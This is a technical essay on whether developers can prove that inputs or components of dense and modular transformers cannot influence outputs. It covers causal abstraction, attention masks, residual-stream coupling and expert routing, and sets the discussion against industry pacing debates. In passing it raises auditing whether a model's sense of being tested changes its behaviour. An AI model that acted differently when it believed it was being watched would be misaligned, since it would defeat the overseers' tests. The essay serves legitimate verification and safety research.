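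The premise that frontier developers will never give up capability has looked less certain since the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not call for a pause. In the part quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the employees say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

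Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

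Anthropic's delay shows that at least one leading developer will accept a real setback for the sake of safety. It might also accept a safer design that set it back by a few weeks, but it would be much less likely to accept one that set it back by several years. The delay also gives Anthropic more time to work on its next model, and neither of its stated aims requires a different architecture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", which fits inspecting a trained model better than designing one from a diagram. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

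Voluntary restraint may not last, either. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the proposed tests and audits could compel compliance. Governments have not been keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

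If a binding law demanded guarantees that dense transformers could not provide, a weaker structured model might become the most capable one that a company could legally sell. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei wants legislation to stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they meet corresponding safety standards. The measures Gupta describes are risk assessments, tests, outside audits and waiting periods, none of which would by itself rule out dense transformers.

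Relying on tests has its own problems. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The capability objection identifies the systems that need assurance, but it does not show that anyone can provide enough of it.

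### Leading now and catching up

Dense transformers, or close relatives of them, lead the current rankings, but that does not show that structured models cannot catch up. The leading systems have had far more money, data and engineering than any compositionally interpretable model, so comparing finished products cannot isolate the effect of the architecture. A fair test would train both kinds of model with the same resources. Researchers have measured the trade-offs of built-in interpretability in some much smaller language models, and OpenAI has trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, but no company is known to have spent a frontier budget on a compositionally interpretable model.

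An approach that is behind can also catch up. Neural networks trailed hand-engineered vision systems for years before one won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Experts have misjudged today's models too. ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar game, but Astra, with its reasoning preserved between requests, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

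But the same pace makes it harder for a structured model to catch up. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A structured model would have to improve faster than its rivals, probably with less money.

Dense models might help build structured ones. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a tool that checked its predictions against the actual results. Someone could draw the diagram of such a program and prove which inputs cannot affect its output, but the proof would not cover Astra itself, which can rewrite the program at any time. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it is unclear how well this approach would work for tasks that have neither.

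## The case for recovering structure inside large models

A dense network's wiring connects everything to everything, but the network can still behave like a much simpler diagram with missing paths. Some researchers therefore take the middle position that developers can keep training dense transformers, as long as someone can show afterwards that the trained model behaves like such a diagram.

Causal abstraction, the main theory of what "behaves like" should mean here, relates a detailed model of a system to a simpler one. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate the theory in string diagrams. Although both helped make the case for designing models from diagrams, they write that matching a neural network to an interpretable causal model can provide "a gold standard kind of interpretability".

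### Matching a network to a diagram

Suppose the bank trains a tiny network to set credit limits, with the postcode coded as a number:

n₁ = income − debts + postcode

n₂ = income − debts − postcode

limit = n₁ + n₂

All three inputs feed both neurons, and both neurons feed the limit, so the wiring rules out nothing. Someone might still suspect that the network behaves like this diagram, in which x again marks a discard:

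```
       limit
         |
    [  double  ]
         |
       margin
         |
    [ subtract ]        x
      |      |          |
    debts  income    postcode
```

Comparing the two requires translating the network's values into the diagram's. The inputs and the limit stay the same, and the margin corresponds to (n₁ + n₂)/2. Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the diagram. For example, setting n₁ to 7 and n₂ to 1 makes the network return a limit of 8. Those settings translate to a margin of 4, which the diagram doubles to 8. The two routes agree for all other settings too, and they agree when nobody intervenes, because both models then compute 2 × (income − debts).

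The interventions detect cases where neurons match a variable perfectly but have no effect on the output. Suppose the network had a third neuron, n₃ = 2 × (income − debts), and computed the limit from n₃ alone. The average of n₁ and n₂ would still equal the margin for every customer, but setting them to 7 and 1 would not change the limit.

Lorenz and Tull write the general requirement as a single equation. Let L be an operation on the detailed model, such as running it with certain neurons held fixed, let H be the matching operation on the simple model, and let τ be the translation. Then

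τ(L(x)) = H(τ(x)) for every x.

The translation usually discards information. In an example from earlier work, 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The simple model records only how many people in each of three groups of 33 vote yes, and whether the petition gets more than 49 votes. There are about 573 million ways to set the first group's votes so that exactly 20 are yes, and the simple model treats them all alike. The equation still holds because only the number of yes votes affects the result.

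Nobody can try every internal value of a large network, so researchers often settle for a weaker requirement called interchange abstraction. They patch in only values that the network produced on other inputs.

Even if all interventions agree, the boxes in the diagram may not be separate parts of the network. Lorenz and Tull give an example in which two boxes in the simple model both rely on one component of the detailed model, so retraining that component could change both boxes. They also define a stricter, component-level abstraction, in which every box must match a diagram of low-level components. Whether this excludes shared components depends on the rules one adopts for redrawing diagrams.

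### Rewriting a network into simpler parts

Causal abstraction tests a diagram that someone already has in mind. Gauderis and colleagues instead want to find the diagram by rewriting the network.

They define an interpretation as two mappings. One assigns each box an explanation based on its place in the diagram, and the other based on what the box computes. The two must commute, meaning they must give the same explanation for the same box. If someone labels a box "subtracts debts from income" because of the wires that enter it, but the box adds the two, the interpretation fails.

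This condition alone allows useless explanations, since "a mathematical function" describes every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require explanations to be faithful, meaning detailed enough to rebuild each box's function to within a chosen tolerance. Among faithful explanations, they prefer the least complex. They measure complexity by description length, which covers the wiring, the contents of the boxes and the difficulty of relating those contents to human concepts. A computer can calculate the first two, but the third depends on the reader.

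Compressive refinement reduces the part that a computer can calculate. It replaces a model with a diagram of simpler parts that computes the same function and takes less space to describe. The bank's network, for example, has eight weights, three into each of its two neurons and one out of each. The diagram needs only three (1 for income, −1 for debts and 2 for the doubling), and the postcode no longer has a path to the limit.

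However, a shorter description doesn't always remove a path from an input to an output. A layer that connects 100 inputs to 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. If a developer can rewrite it so that everything passes through five intermediate values, it needs only 1,000, but every input may still reach every output. The same problem limits a theorem that Gauderis and colleagues cite as a reason for optimism. The theorem implies that any efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of parts with only a few inputs each. But adding a thousand numbers requires only parts with two inputs each, and every number still affects the total. A developer who wants to guarantee that an input has no influence on an output has to search specifically for missing paths, not just for short descriptions.

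The framework is theoretical so far, and automated refinement remains future work. OpenAI researchers have tried a more direct link by training "bridges" that translate between a dense model and a weight-sparse one.

### How a missing path carries over

Let f(a, b) be the network's output, a single number, and let h be the function that the diagram computes. The diagram has no path from b to the output, so h depends only on a. If the two match exactly on all inputs, then

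f(a, b) = h(a) = f(a, b′) for every a, b and b′,

and b has no influence on the network's output either. In the bank's case, the diagram proves that the postcode cannot affect the limit, although the network's wiring connects them. This is functional no-influence, because it rests on the trained weights.

The argument uses only the unaltered network's inputs and outputs. Interventions matter for claims about how the network works internally, such as the claim that income affects the limit only through the margin. If the output translation loses information, the guarantee covers only the information that remains. In the voting example, a factor proven unable to change whether the petition passes could still change the total from 60 to 70.

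Exact matches are unlikely in a large trained network, so a realistic result would be a match to within some error e:

|f(a, b) − h(a)| ≤ e for every a and b.

Changing b to b′ can then change the output by at most

|f(a, b) − f(a, b′)| ≤ |f(a, b) − h(a)| + |h(a) − f(a, b′)| ≤ e + e = 2e.

If the diagram always predicts the credit limit to within £50, the postcode can change the limit by at most £100. The change can reach £100 because the network could be £50 above the diagram for one postcode and £50 below it for another. In general, if the diagram's error is at most e, an approximate match shows that the postcode's effect is at most 2e, not that it is zero.

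This can still provide an exact guarantee about some decisions. Suppose the bank approves applicants who score at least 600, and the diagram is always within 5 points of the network. Anyone who scores 605 or more in the diagram will be approved whatever their postcode, and anyone who scores below 595 will be refused. The postcode can decide the outcome only for applicants in between. Such guarantees are harder to give for text because each word a language model generates depends on the words before it. A small change in the logits may change one word, which may then change the rest of the reply.

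The bound holds only for inputs where someone has established it, so the comparison requires establishing it for both (a, b) and (a, b′). Real data may contain few pairs of customers who differ only in their postcode. A bound on the average error gives even less assurance, because a diagram that is wrong by £1 on average could be wrong by £50 for up to 2% of customers. Gauderis and colleagues let users restrict the measurement of faithfulness to the data that matters to them, which is sensible for explaining ordinary behaviour but leaves rare or hostile inputs uncovered.

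The error e also has to describe the whole model, because small errors in the parts can grow as they pass through later parts. If ten boxes run in sequence, and each is accurate to within 0.001 but can double any difference in its input, the total error could reach 1.023, about a thousand times the error of one box. When researchers instead simplify a whole model in stages, the errors at most add up. If the first simplification changes the output by at most e₁ and the second by at most e₂, the final diagram is within e₁ + e₂ of the original. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that every good measure of abstraction error should add up in this way, and prove that theirs does. Likewise, if further training changes the network's output by at most d, the old diagram is still accurate to within e + d. But someone would have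 to prove the bound on d, and the change may not be small.

If a recovered diagram were accurate enough, the developer could deploy it in place of the network, and any path missing from the diagram would then be missing from the deployed system too. But the diagram would have to cover everything the model does, and an extracted circuit usually covers one narrow behaviour.

### Can any network match any diagram?

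A more recent result strengthens Tull and colleagues' doubt that people can find human concepts in a network after training. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. Roughly speaking, the translation can then recover the input from the internal state and compute the value of the algorithm's variable itself, so the match reveals little about the network.

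Sutter and colleagues tested this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a flexible enough translation, the models matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of interventions. Only runs with an intervention count toward this score, so a model that cannot do the task on its own can still score 100%.

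Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, such as (n₁ + n₂)/2, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some information nonlinearly. Researchers who use only linear translations may therefore miss real structure, though more flexible translations could lead them to find structure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity. But they found that simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity needed seems to reflect something about what the network has learned.

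This objection mostly doesn't apply to a claim that an input never affects an output, because the translations for the network's inputs and outputs are fixed in advance. In an example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a small network handles true-or-false problems, where an input of 1 means "true", 0 means "false", and a positive output means "true". Researchers have to discover only the translations in between. However flexible those are, they cannot make an unaltered network match a diagram that gives different answers.

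The objection is much more serious for claims about a model's internal variables, which include some of the most valuable safety claims. For example, a developer might want to show that a model's estimate of whether it is being tested does not affect its behavior. No input wire carries that estimate, so someone would have to find it inside the model and defend the translation used to read it.

Even without the triviality problem, finding the right translation can be difficult. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a network built by hand to implement a known algorithm with one trained on the same task. Inspecting the trained network's weights doesn't reveal whether it implements the algorithm. The algorithm matched only after researchers learned a transformation of the network's internal values.

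### Complex systems and their exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken picture of AI. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of weak connections together produce the behaviour. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should not expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. If that were possible, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller.

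This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of everything a model does. Like Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes, however, it does not rule out a true statement about a single property. The weather example also partly supports causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull give the thermodynamic description of a gas as an example of abstraction, and their framework allows one high-level variable to depend on many low-level ones. But high-level descriptions of complex systems are usually approximate, so they would support bounds on influence more often than proofs that there is no influence.

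Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more damaging argument, that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases no simple rule covers, and that compression loses these cases first. Risks often arise in these cases. A diagram that predicts the model well on common inputs but fails on strange ones has a small average error and a large worst-case error, and the 2e argument needs a bound on the worst-case error. Proving that bound from the weights would answer the objection, but more tests on ordinary data would not.

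They also point to the field's record. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which try to re-express a network's activations using a small number of active features. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful and says that the number of success stories is rising fast. But successfully explaining or steering a model can be useful without establishing a bound on influence, so the two sides may partly be judging the field by different standards.

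Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. A developer could use it to weaken an unwanted influence without first recovering a circuit. Showing that the influence was gone would still require a proof covering all inputs.

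## What the wiring of a standard transformer rules out

A standard transformer's diagram lacks a few paths, both between positions in the text and between components. Where no path leads from one part to another, the first provably cannot influence the second at all, whatever the input or weights. Few of these proofs would help a safety argument much.

### Between positions, the mask decides

Whether a diagram shows that a path is missing can depend on how detailed the diagram is. Tull and colleagues draw each attention head in a transformer encoder as a single box that takes the vectors at all positions and returns new vectors for all positions. This diagram doesn't rule out any influence between positions. Finding missing paths requires drawing the inside of the box, with a separate wire for each pair of positions.

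Only attention carries information between positions. The embedding, the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps (which rescale a vector before a block reads it) handle each position separately, so *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) leaves them out when mapping how information flows through a text. That leaves the attention mask, a table in which the designer marks which positions each position may read.

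The mask takes effect while a head computes its weights. For positions i and j, the head computes a score sᵢⱼ and adds a mask value Mᵢⱼ, which is 0 if i may read j and −∞ if it may not. It then converts the sums into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + Mᵢₖ).

Because exp(−∞) = 0, a forbidden position gets a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the softmax denominator, so it cannot change the weights of the other positions.

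Language models that generate text generally use a causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. Under this mask a later token can never affect an earlier output. The proof goes layer by layer:

1. Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on token t and its place in the text.
2. Suppose that, after some layer, the vector at every position depends only on tokens up to that position. In the next layer, position t reads only positions up to t, and none of their vectors depends on a token after t. The MLP block then works on position t alone. The new vector at t therefore still depends only on tokens up to t.

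By induction, this is true after any number of layers, whatever the weights. For example, changing token 50 does not change any vector or prediction at positions 1 to 49.

Developers rely on this guarantee during training, when the model predicts the next token at every position at once. If position 49 had access to token 50, the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it. Li and Guo use similar reasoning to design a mask that lets each position use the words on both sides but never its own token, which the model has to predict. The causal guarantee also saves computation after training. If a bank puts the same instructions before every customer's message, it can compute the vectors for the instructions once and reuse them, because the messages that follow can't change them.

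The guarantee applies to tokens, so typing more letters can still change an earlier position. For example, adding "er" after "bank" may turn the token "bank" into "banker". The proof also assumes that only attention moves information between positions. Some mixture-of-experts routers break that assumption because they limit how many tokens each expert can process, so a later token can displace an earlier one.

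The causal mask does not limit which parts of the prompt can influence the reply, because the reply comes after all of them. The final position of the prompt can read every earlier token in the first layer. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so, apart from rounding, each head gives all of those tokens a weight above zero. In a text of 8,192 tokens, the mask rules out influence for nearly half of the roughly 67 million ordered pairs of positions, but none of the excluded pairs leads to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. If a customer's letter contains a postcode, the wiring does not prevent it from appearing in the answer. A designer could block more connections, for instance by masking text according to how far the developer trusts its source, but a standard transformer does not have these extra restrictions.

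### Reachability as a power of the mask

For more complicated masks, a matrix B can be used to track which tokens can influence each position. Let Bᵢⱼ = 1 if position i can use position j in one layer, and 0 otherwise. The residual stream carries each position's own vector forward, so Bᵢᵢ is always 1. After two layers, position i can depend on token j if Bᵢₖ = 1 and Bₖⱼ = 1 for some position k. This is the rule for multiplying B by itself, except that 1 + 1 counts as 1. If all L layers use the same mask, a one in row i, column j of Bᴸ means that token j can influence position i, and a zero proves that the wiring prevents it.

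Suppose a text has five tokens, and each position reads itself and the one before it. Each row below belongs to the position that reads, and each column to the token that it might depend on:

```
        one layer (B)          two layers (B²)

        1  0  0  0  0          1  0  0  0  0
        1  1  0  0  0          1  1  0  0  0
        0  1  1  0  0          1  1  1  0  0
        0  0  1  1  0          0  1  1  1  0
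        0  0  0  1  1          0  0  1  1  1
```

B² has a zero in its bottom left corner, so token 1 cannot affect the prediction at position 5 in a two-layer model. This guarantee does not hold with four layers, because B⁴ has ones everywhere on and below the diagonal.

Li and Guo prove that an extra layer can turn a zero in the matrix into a one but never the reverse, because every position keeps its own vector. The matrix has finitely many entries, so the pattern must eventually stop changing. For the causal mask, B² = B, so the pattern is final after one layer.

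The Hasse diagram of the final pattern keeps only the arrows that do not follow from other arrows. For a causal mask, the diagram is a single chain from the first token through each token in order to the last. The mask in the example gives the same chain, because with enough layers it permits the same influences. The diagram therefore describes a network deep enough to reach the final pattern. A claim about a particular model must be based on its actual number of layers and, if the masks differ between layers, on the product of their matrices in layer order.

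### A window of four tokens

Some developers save computation with a sliding window, in which each position reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. Mistral and Gemma 2 are two families of models that use it. Take a window of 4 tokens, including the current one, and a model with three layers. The prediction at position 20 can depend on these tokens:

```
        after layer 1        17 to 20
        after layer 2        14 to 20
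        after layer 3        11 to 20
```

Each layer extends the range by three, because position 17 has already received input from positions 14 to 16. After three layers, the prediction at position 20 can depend on tokens at most 9 positions back, so token 10 cannot affect it. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (Yang, 2026) gives the general rule that, with windows of w tokens and L layers, position t cannot depend on anything before position t − L(w − 1). Training cannot create a path outside this range, though it may leave paths within it unused.

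In a model of more realistic size, the wiring excludes a substantial part of a long text. Yang trained a 20-layer model with windows of 128 tokens, giving it a range of 20 × 127 = 2,540 tokens. In a text of 8,192 tokens, the first 5,651 cannot affect the model's last prediction.

Yang also tested a stricter mask, which divides the text into fixed blocks of 128 tokens and lets each position read only the earlier part of its own block. The first token of a block then cannot depend on the token just before it, however many layers the model has. In the test, the model had to identify which of four candidate tokens had appeared earlier in the text. Each question came in four versions, one for each correct answer. When the answer lay in a block the model could not reach, it scored exactly 25%, because the text it could access was identical in all four versions, so it gave the same answer each time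 and was right once.

This is a very clear demonstration of structural no-influence, but the model with fixed blocks was also much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens that remain plausible as the next one) was 30.4, against 21.5 for the same design with full attention. The model with sliding windows throughout scored 23.3. When Yang made every fourth layer of the sliding-window model a full-attention layer, its perplexity fell to 21.3, slightly better than with full attention throughout. All of these models had only about 200 million parameters, but the comparison suggests why developers like to mix the two kinds of layer.

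One full-attention layer is enough to remove the guarantee. If it comes last, it attends directly to every earlier position, and if it comes first, every position depends on all earlier tokens before the windowed layers run. In Yang's mixed models, a missing connection in the other layers only delays newly computed information until the next full-attention layer.

Generated text can also carry information past the window. In the small example, the model's output after token 20 can depend on token 11. That output becomes token 21, which can affect the prediction at position 25, 14 tokens after token 11. The 9-token limit holds for a fixed text, but it does not limit what can influence a long reply. A diagram of the deployed system therefore needs a wire from each output back to the next input.

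### Between components, the stream connects almost everything

An auditor may also want to know whether one component can affect another, for instance whether one that detects testing can affect the component that shapes the answer. In layer i of a model with 12 attention heads per layer, the attention block and the MLP block add these two terms to the residual stream:

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = h₁(r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾) + … + h₁₂(r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

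m⁽ⁱ⁾ = MLP(r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ stands for the stream at all positions just before layer i, and h₁ to h₁₂ are the heads. Adding up these terms for three layers, starting from the embedding e, gives the input to layer 4:

r⁽³⁾ = e + a⁽¹⁾ + m⁽¹⁾ + a⁽²⁾ + m⁽²⁾ + a⁽³⁾ + m⁽³⁾.

The sum contains the output of every component in the first three layers, so each of those components has a path to every component in layer 4. The same is true of any later layer.

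GPT-2 small has 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks), which make 24,180 ordered pairs. In 11,298 of those pairs, the first component has a path to the second. In the remaining 12,882, the first cannot influence the second, but this always follows from the order of computation. A later component cannot affect an earlier one, and heads in the same layer cannot affect each other because they run in parallel. These limits hold only while the model processes a fixed text, since a late component can help choose a word that every component then processes at the next step.

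All 156 components have a path to the prediction of the next word. The wiring rules out only the influence of the last layer's outputs at earlier positions, because no later attention head can carry them to the final position. This doesn't exclude any component, since those in the last layer also act at the final position.

The number of paths is enormous. Within one layer, a path can skip the attention block or pass through one of its 12 heads, which gives 13 options. It can then pass through the MLP block or skip it, which gives 2. Across 12 layers, the number of paths from the embedding to the output is

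(13 × 2)¹² = 26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶.

This count ignores the positions that a path visits. It also treats each head as having one input, but Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one: by changing what the later head looks for, what it compares that with, or what it copies. Counting these separately gives 37 options instead of 13 at each attention block, and about 2.7 × 10²² paths in all.

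A structural claim that one component cannot influence another fails if even one path between them remains. To rule out all influence from one head in layer 1 on one head in layer 12, a designer would have to cut 2 × 26¹⁰ paths, or about 280 trillion. They all run through the residual stream, so cutting the stream would remove them all, but it would also disconnect the other components.

### Why separate subspaces do not restore the claim

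The stream is wide, so components might share it without interfering. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can therefore easily write to disjoint subspaces (sets of directions that do not overlap) and avoid interacting.

Virtual weights measure how directly one component affects another. They are the product of the matrix that the earlier component uses to write to the residual stream and the matrix that the later one uses to read from it. Suppose the stream has three numbers, head A writes only to the first, and head B reads only the third. The virtual weight between them is zero, so B takes nothing directly from A. But this lack of influence is only functional, because it depends on learned weights that further training could change.

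There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce exact zeros. If heads A and B have 64 dimensions each, the virtual weights between them form a table with 4,096 entries, and every entry must be zero for each of the three ways in which A could directly affect B. Only a vanishingly small fraction of possible weight settings satisfy so many equations exactly. Even for two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04, which is small but not zero. The effects of A on B through all the indirect routes in the layers between them would also have to be zero.

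The residual stream also has too few dimensions to give each component its own. Giving each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads its own 64 dimensions would take 9,216 dimensions, 12 times as many as the stream has, before counting the MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. They saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading information and writing its negative. Such a component could greatly weaken the information's influence, but would remove it completely only if what it wrote cancelled the original exactly on every input.

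### Coupling through normalisation

Suppose a developer somehow made every virtual weight between two components exactly zero, on the direct route and all the indirect ones. Normalisation would still connect them. Before a block reads the stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its length, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Leaving out constant factors and small technical additions, the k-th number becomes

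x̂ₖ = xₖ / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²),

where d is the number of dimensions. Everything that any component has written to the stream contributes to the denominator.

For example, suppose the stream has two numbers, and head A writes only to the second while head B reads only the first. If the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, so after normalization B receives 3/5 = 0.6. If A writes something different and the stream becomes (3, 0), its length is 3 and B receives 3/3 = 1. A's change therefore raises B's input by two-thirds, even though B doesn't read the number A changed.

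The effect is usually far smaller in a wide stream. If a component adds a vector that is 1% as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the total length increases by a factor of √(1 + 0.01²), or about 1.00005. Every later block then receives values about 0.005% smaller.

The coupling extends to the output, because models usually normalise the stream once more before computing the logits. A last-layer component that writes only in directions the unembedding ignores still multiplies all the logits by the same factor. The most likely token stays the same, but its probability changes. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%, and halving both logits lowers it to 73%. A claim about which token ranks first might therefore hold even if a claim about probabilities fails.

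Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because, "up to a variable scaling", it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. This simplification is sensible for working out what a head does, but a no-influence claim must account for the scaling because it varies with everything in the stream. They expect developers could instead use batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers after training. That would remove this coupling, but not the overlap between read and write directions.

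Normalisation preserves the guarantees about positions because the model computes the length of each position's vector separately. For example, the causal mask still stops token 50 from affecting position 49.

### How widely components read the stream

More recent research suggests that some information spreads well beyond a few components, so the overlaps between components may be more than noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines directions in the stream that make a model more likely to produce particular words. For each token and layer, the researchers estimated how a slight change to the stream would affect the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts.

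These directions matched the input weights of later components far more broadly than other directions did, from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. The paper compares this to a broadcast that many circuits can pick up. About 25 of the directions were typically active at once, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the stream.

Some of the most useful information in a large model therefore seems to be the hardest to confine. An auditor who wanted to isolate one of these concepts would have to deal with the many components that read it. The other 90% or more of the variation may be less widely shared, but the researchers do not claim that it divides into self-contained modules. Their measurements are averages and cover only concepts that a single token can name, so they cannot establish whether a particular component affects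 another.

### Paths that carry almost nothing

A defender of dense transformers could reply that a path is harmless if hardly anything passes along it. Tull and colleagues expect trained networks to have approximate no-influence relations, and a change of 0.005% seems like a good example. Elhage and colleagues found some support for this in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Most of its heads had no substantial interaction across layers. The main exception was one first-layer head, whose output was used by several second-layer heads. A software bug affected the original diagram of these measurements, and they later corrected the diagram.

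But "substantial" here means more than chance would suggest. Elhage and colleagues measured the overlap between two heads' matrices and subtracted the overlap that random matrices of the same shape would have. Most pairs of heads scored below that baseline, but they may still interact to some degree.

The heads that did interact also show why a small effect on most inputs is weak evidence about the rest. The head in the first layer mainly records the previous token at each position. Some heads in the second layer, called induction heads, use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a letter mentions "Ms Okafor" and "Ms" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. When the current token has not appeared before, the head puts its attention on the first position and does nothing.

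The path from "Okafor" to the model's predictions may therefore have almost no effect for hundreds of words and then largely determine the next one. An auditor who tested only letters in which no title appeared twice would find a negligible effect. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the behaviour is not limited to text that resembles the training data.

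Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest the same. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, barely changed the model's scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, but it reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that required two unspoken steps of reasoning.

A claim that an effect is always negligible could still be true, and it might be all a developer needs. But the diagram cannot support that claim, because it shows only that a path exists. To turn the 0.005% estimate into a guarantee, someone would have to use the trained weights to bound how large the component's output can become relative to the rest of the stream, on any possible text, and how much the later layers can magnify the difference.

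## Whether modular architectures restore no-influence claims

In a standard transformer, the residual stream connects almost every component to every later one. A developer can remove some of these paths by dividing the model, its training data or the software around it into modules. This can produce guarantees, but they depend on what selects the modules that run and on what those modules share.

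### Experts that a token does not use

Mixture-of-experts models are the obvious place to start, because large companies already build them. In each layer, the router multiplies the residual stream at a token position, x, by a matrix of learned weights, which gives every expert a score. The model then runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted results:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top K experts.

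Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) work with several open models of this kind in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. Each layer uses 8 of these experts per token, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

An expert outside the top 8 adds exactly nothing at that position. If expert 17 in layer 5 never ran during a past conversation, changing its internal weights would have left the whole conversation the same, provided that the router and any random word choices stayed the same. An auditor can establish this from a log of which experts ran, without knowing what expert 17 does.

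A claim about future conversations is much harder to support, because the router reads all of x, which can carry information from any earlier token. If the eighth-best expert scores 2.00 and the ninth 1.99, a tiny change caused by a distant word can swap them. Each layer of the Qwen model can choose among about 410 trillion sets of 8 experts, so the diagram in effect depends on the text. To prove that expert 17 never runs on a certain kind of text, someone would have to establish functional no-influence by showing from the weights that the expert's score on such text is always too low.

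An expert that is idle at the position where the model predicts the next word can still influence the prediction, because it may have run at an earlier position and attention can carry its result forward. If routers spread tokens evenly and independently, each expert would process about 31 tokens in every 1,000, and the chance of an expert processing none of the 1,000 would be about 1 in 60 trillion. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, so a specialised expert may well stay idle through a long conversation, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

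A model's reply can also depend on other people's requests. Servers usually process many requests in one batch, and where a router limits the number of tokens per expert, the whole batch may share that limit. Suppose a batch has 1,024 tokens and each token uses 8 of 256 experts. The average expert then receives 32 tokens, and the developer might set a limit of 40. If one customer's text fills all 40 places in an expert, another customer's token has to skip that expert or use a different one. One customer's message can therefore change another's reply, although a diagram of either request alone shows no connection. The developer can prevent this by removing the limit or applying it to each request separately. Even then, the size of the batch may change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them, so an exact guarantee may also require fixing that order.

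### Modules tied to training data

If an access list rather than a learned router chooses the modules, the developer can know in advance which ones will stay off. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, apply this idea to a company whose engineers may each see only some of its code. The company wants one coding assistant that learns from all the code but never reveals a project to someone without access to it.

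They divide the training data into domains, such as one for each project, and define the guarantee they want precisely. If two training sets agree on every domain a user may access, models trained on them must give the same probability distribution over outputs for every query from that user, however much the sets differ elsewhere. This is a no-influence claim in which the inputs include the training data.

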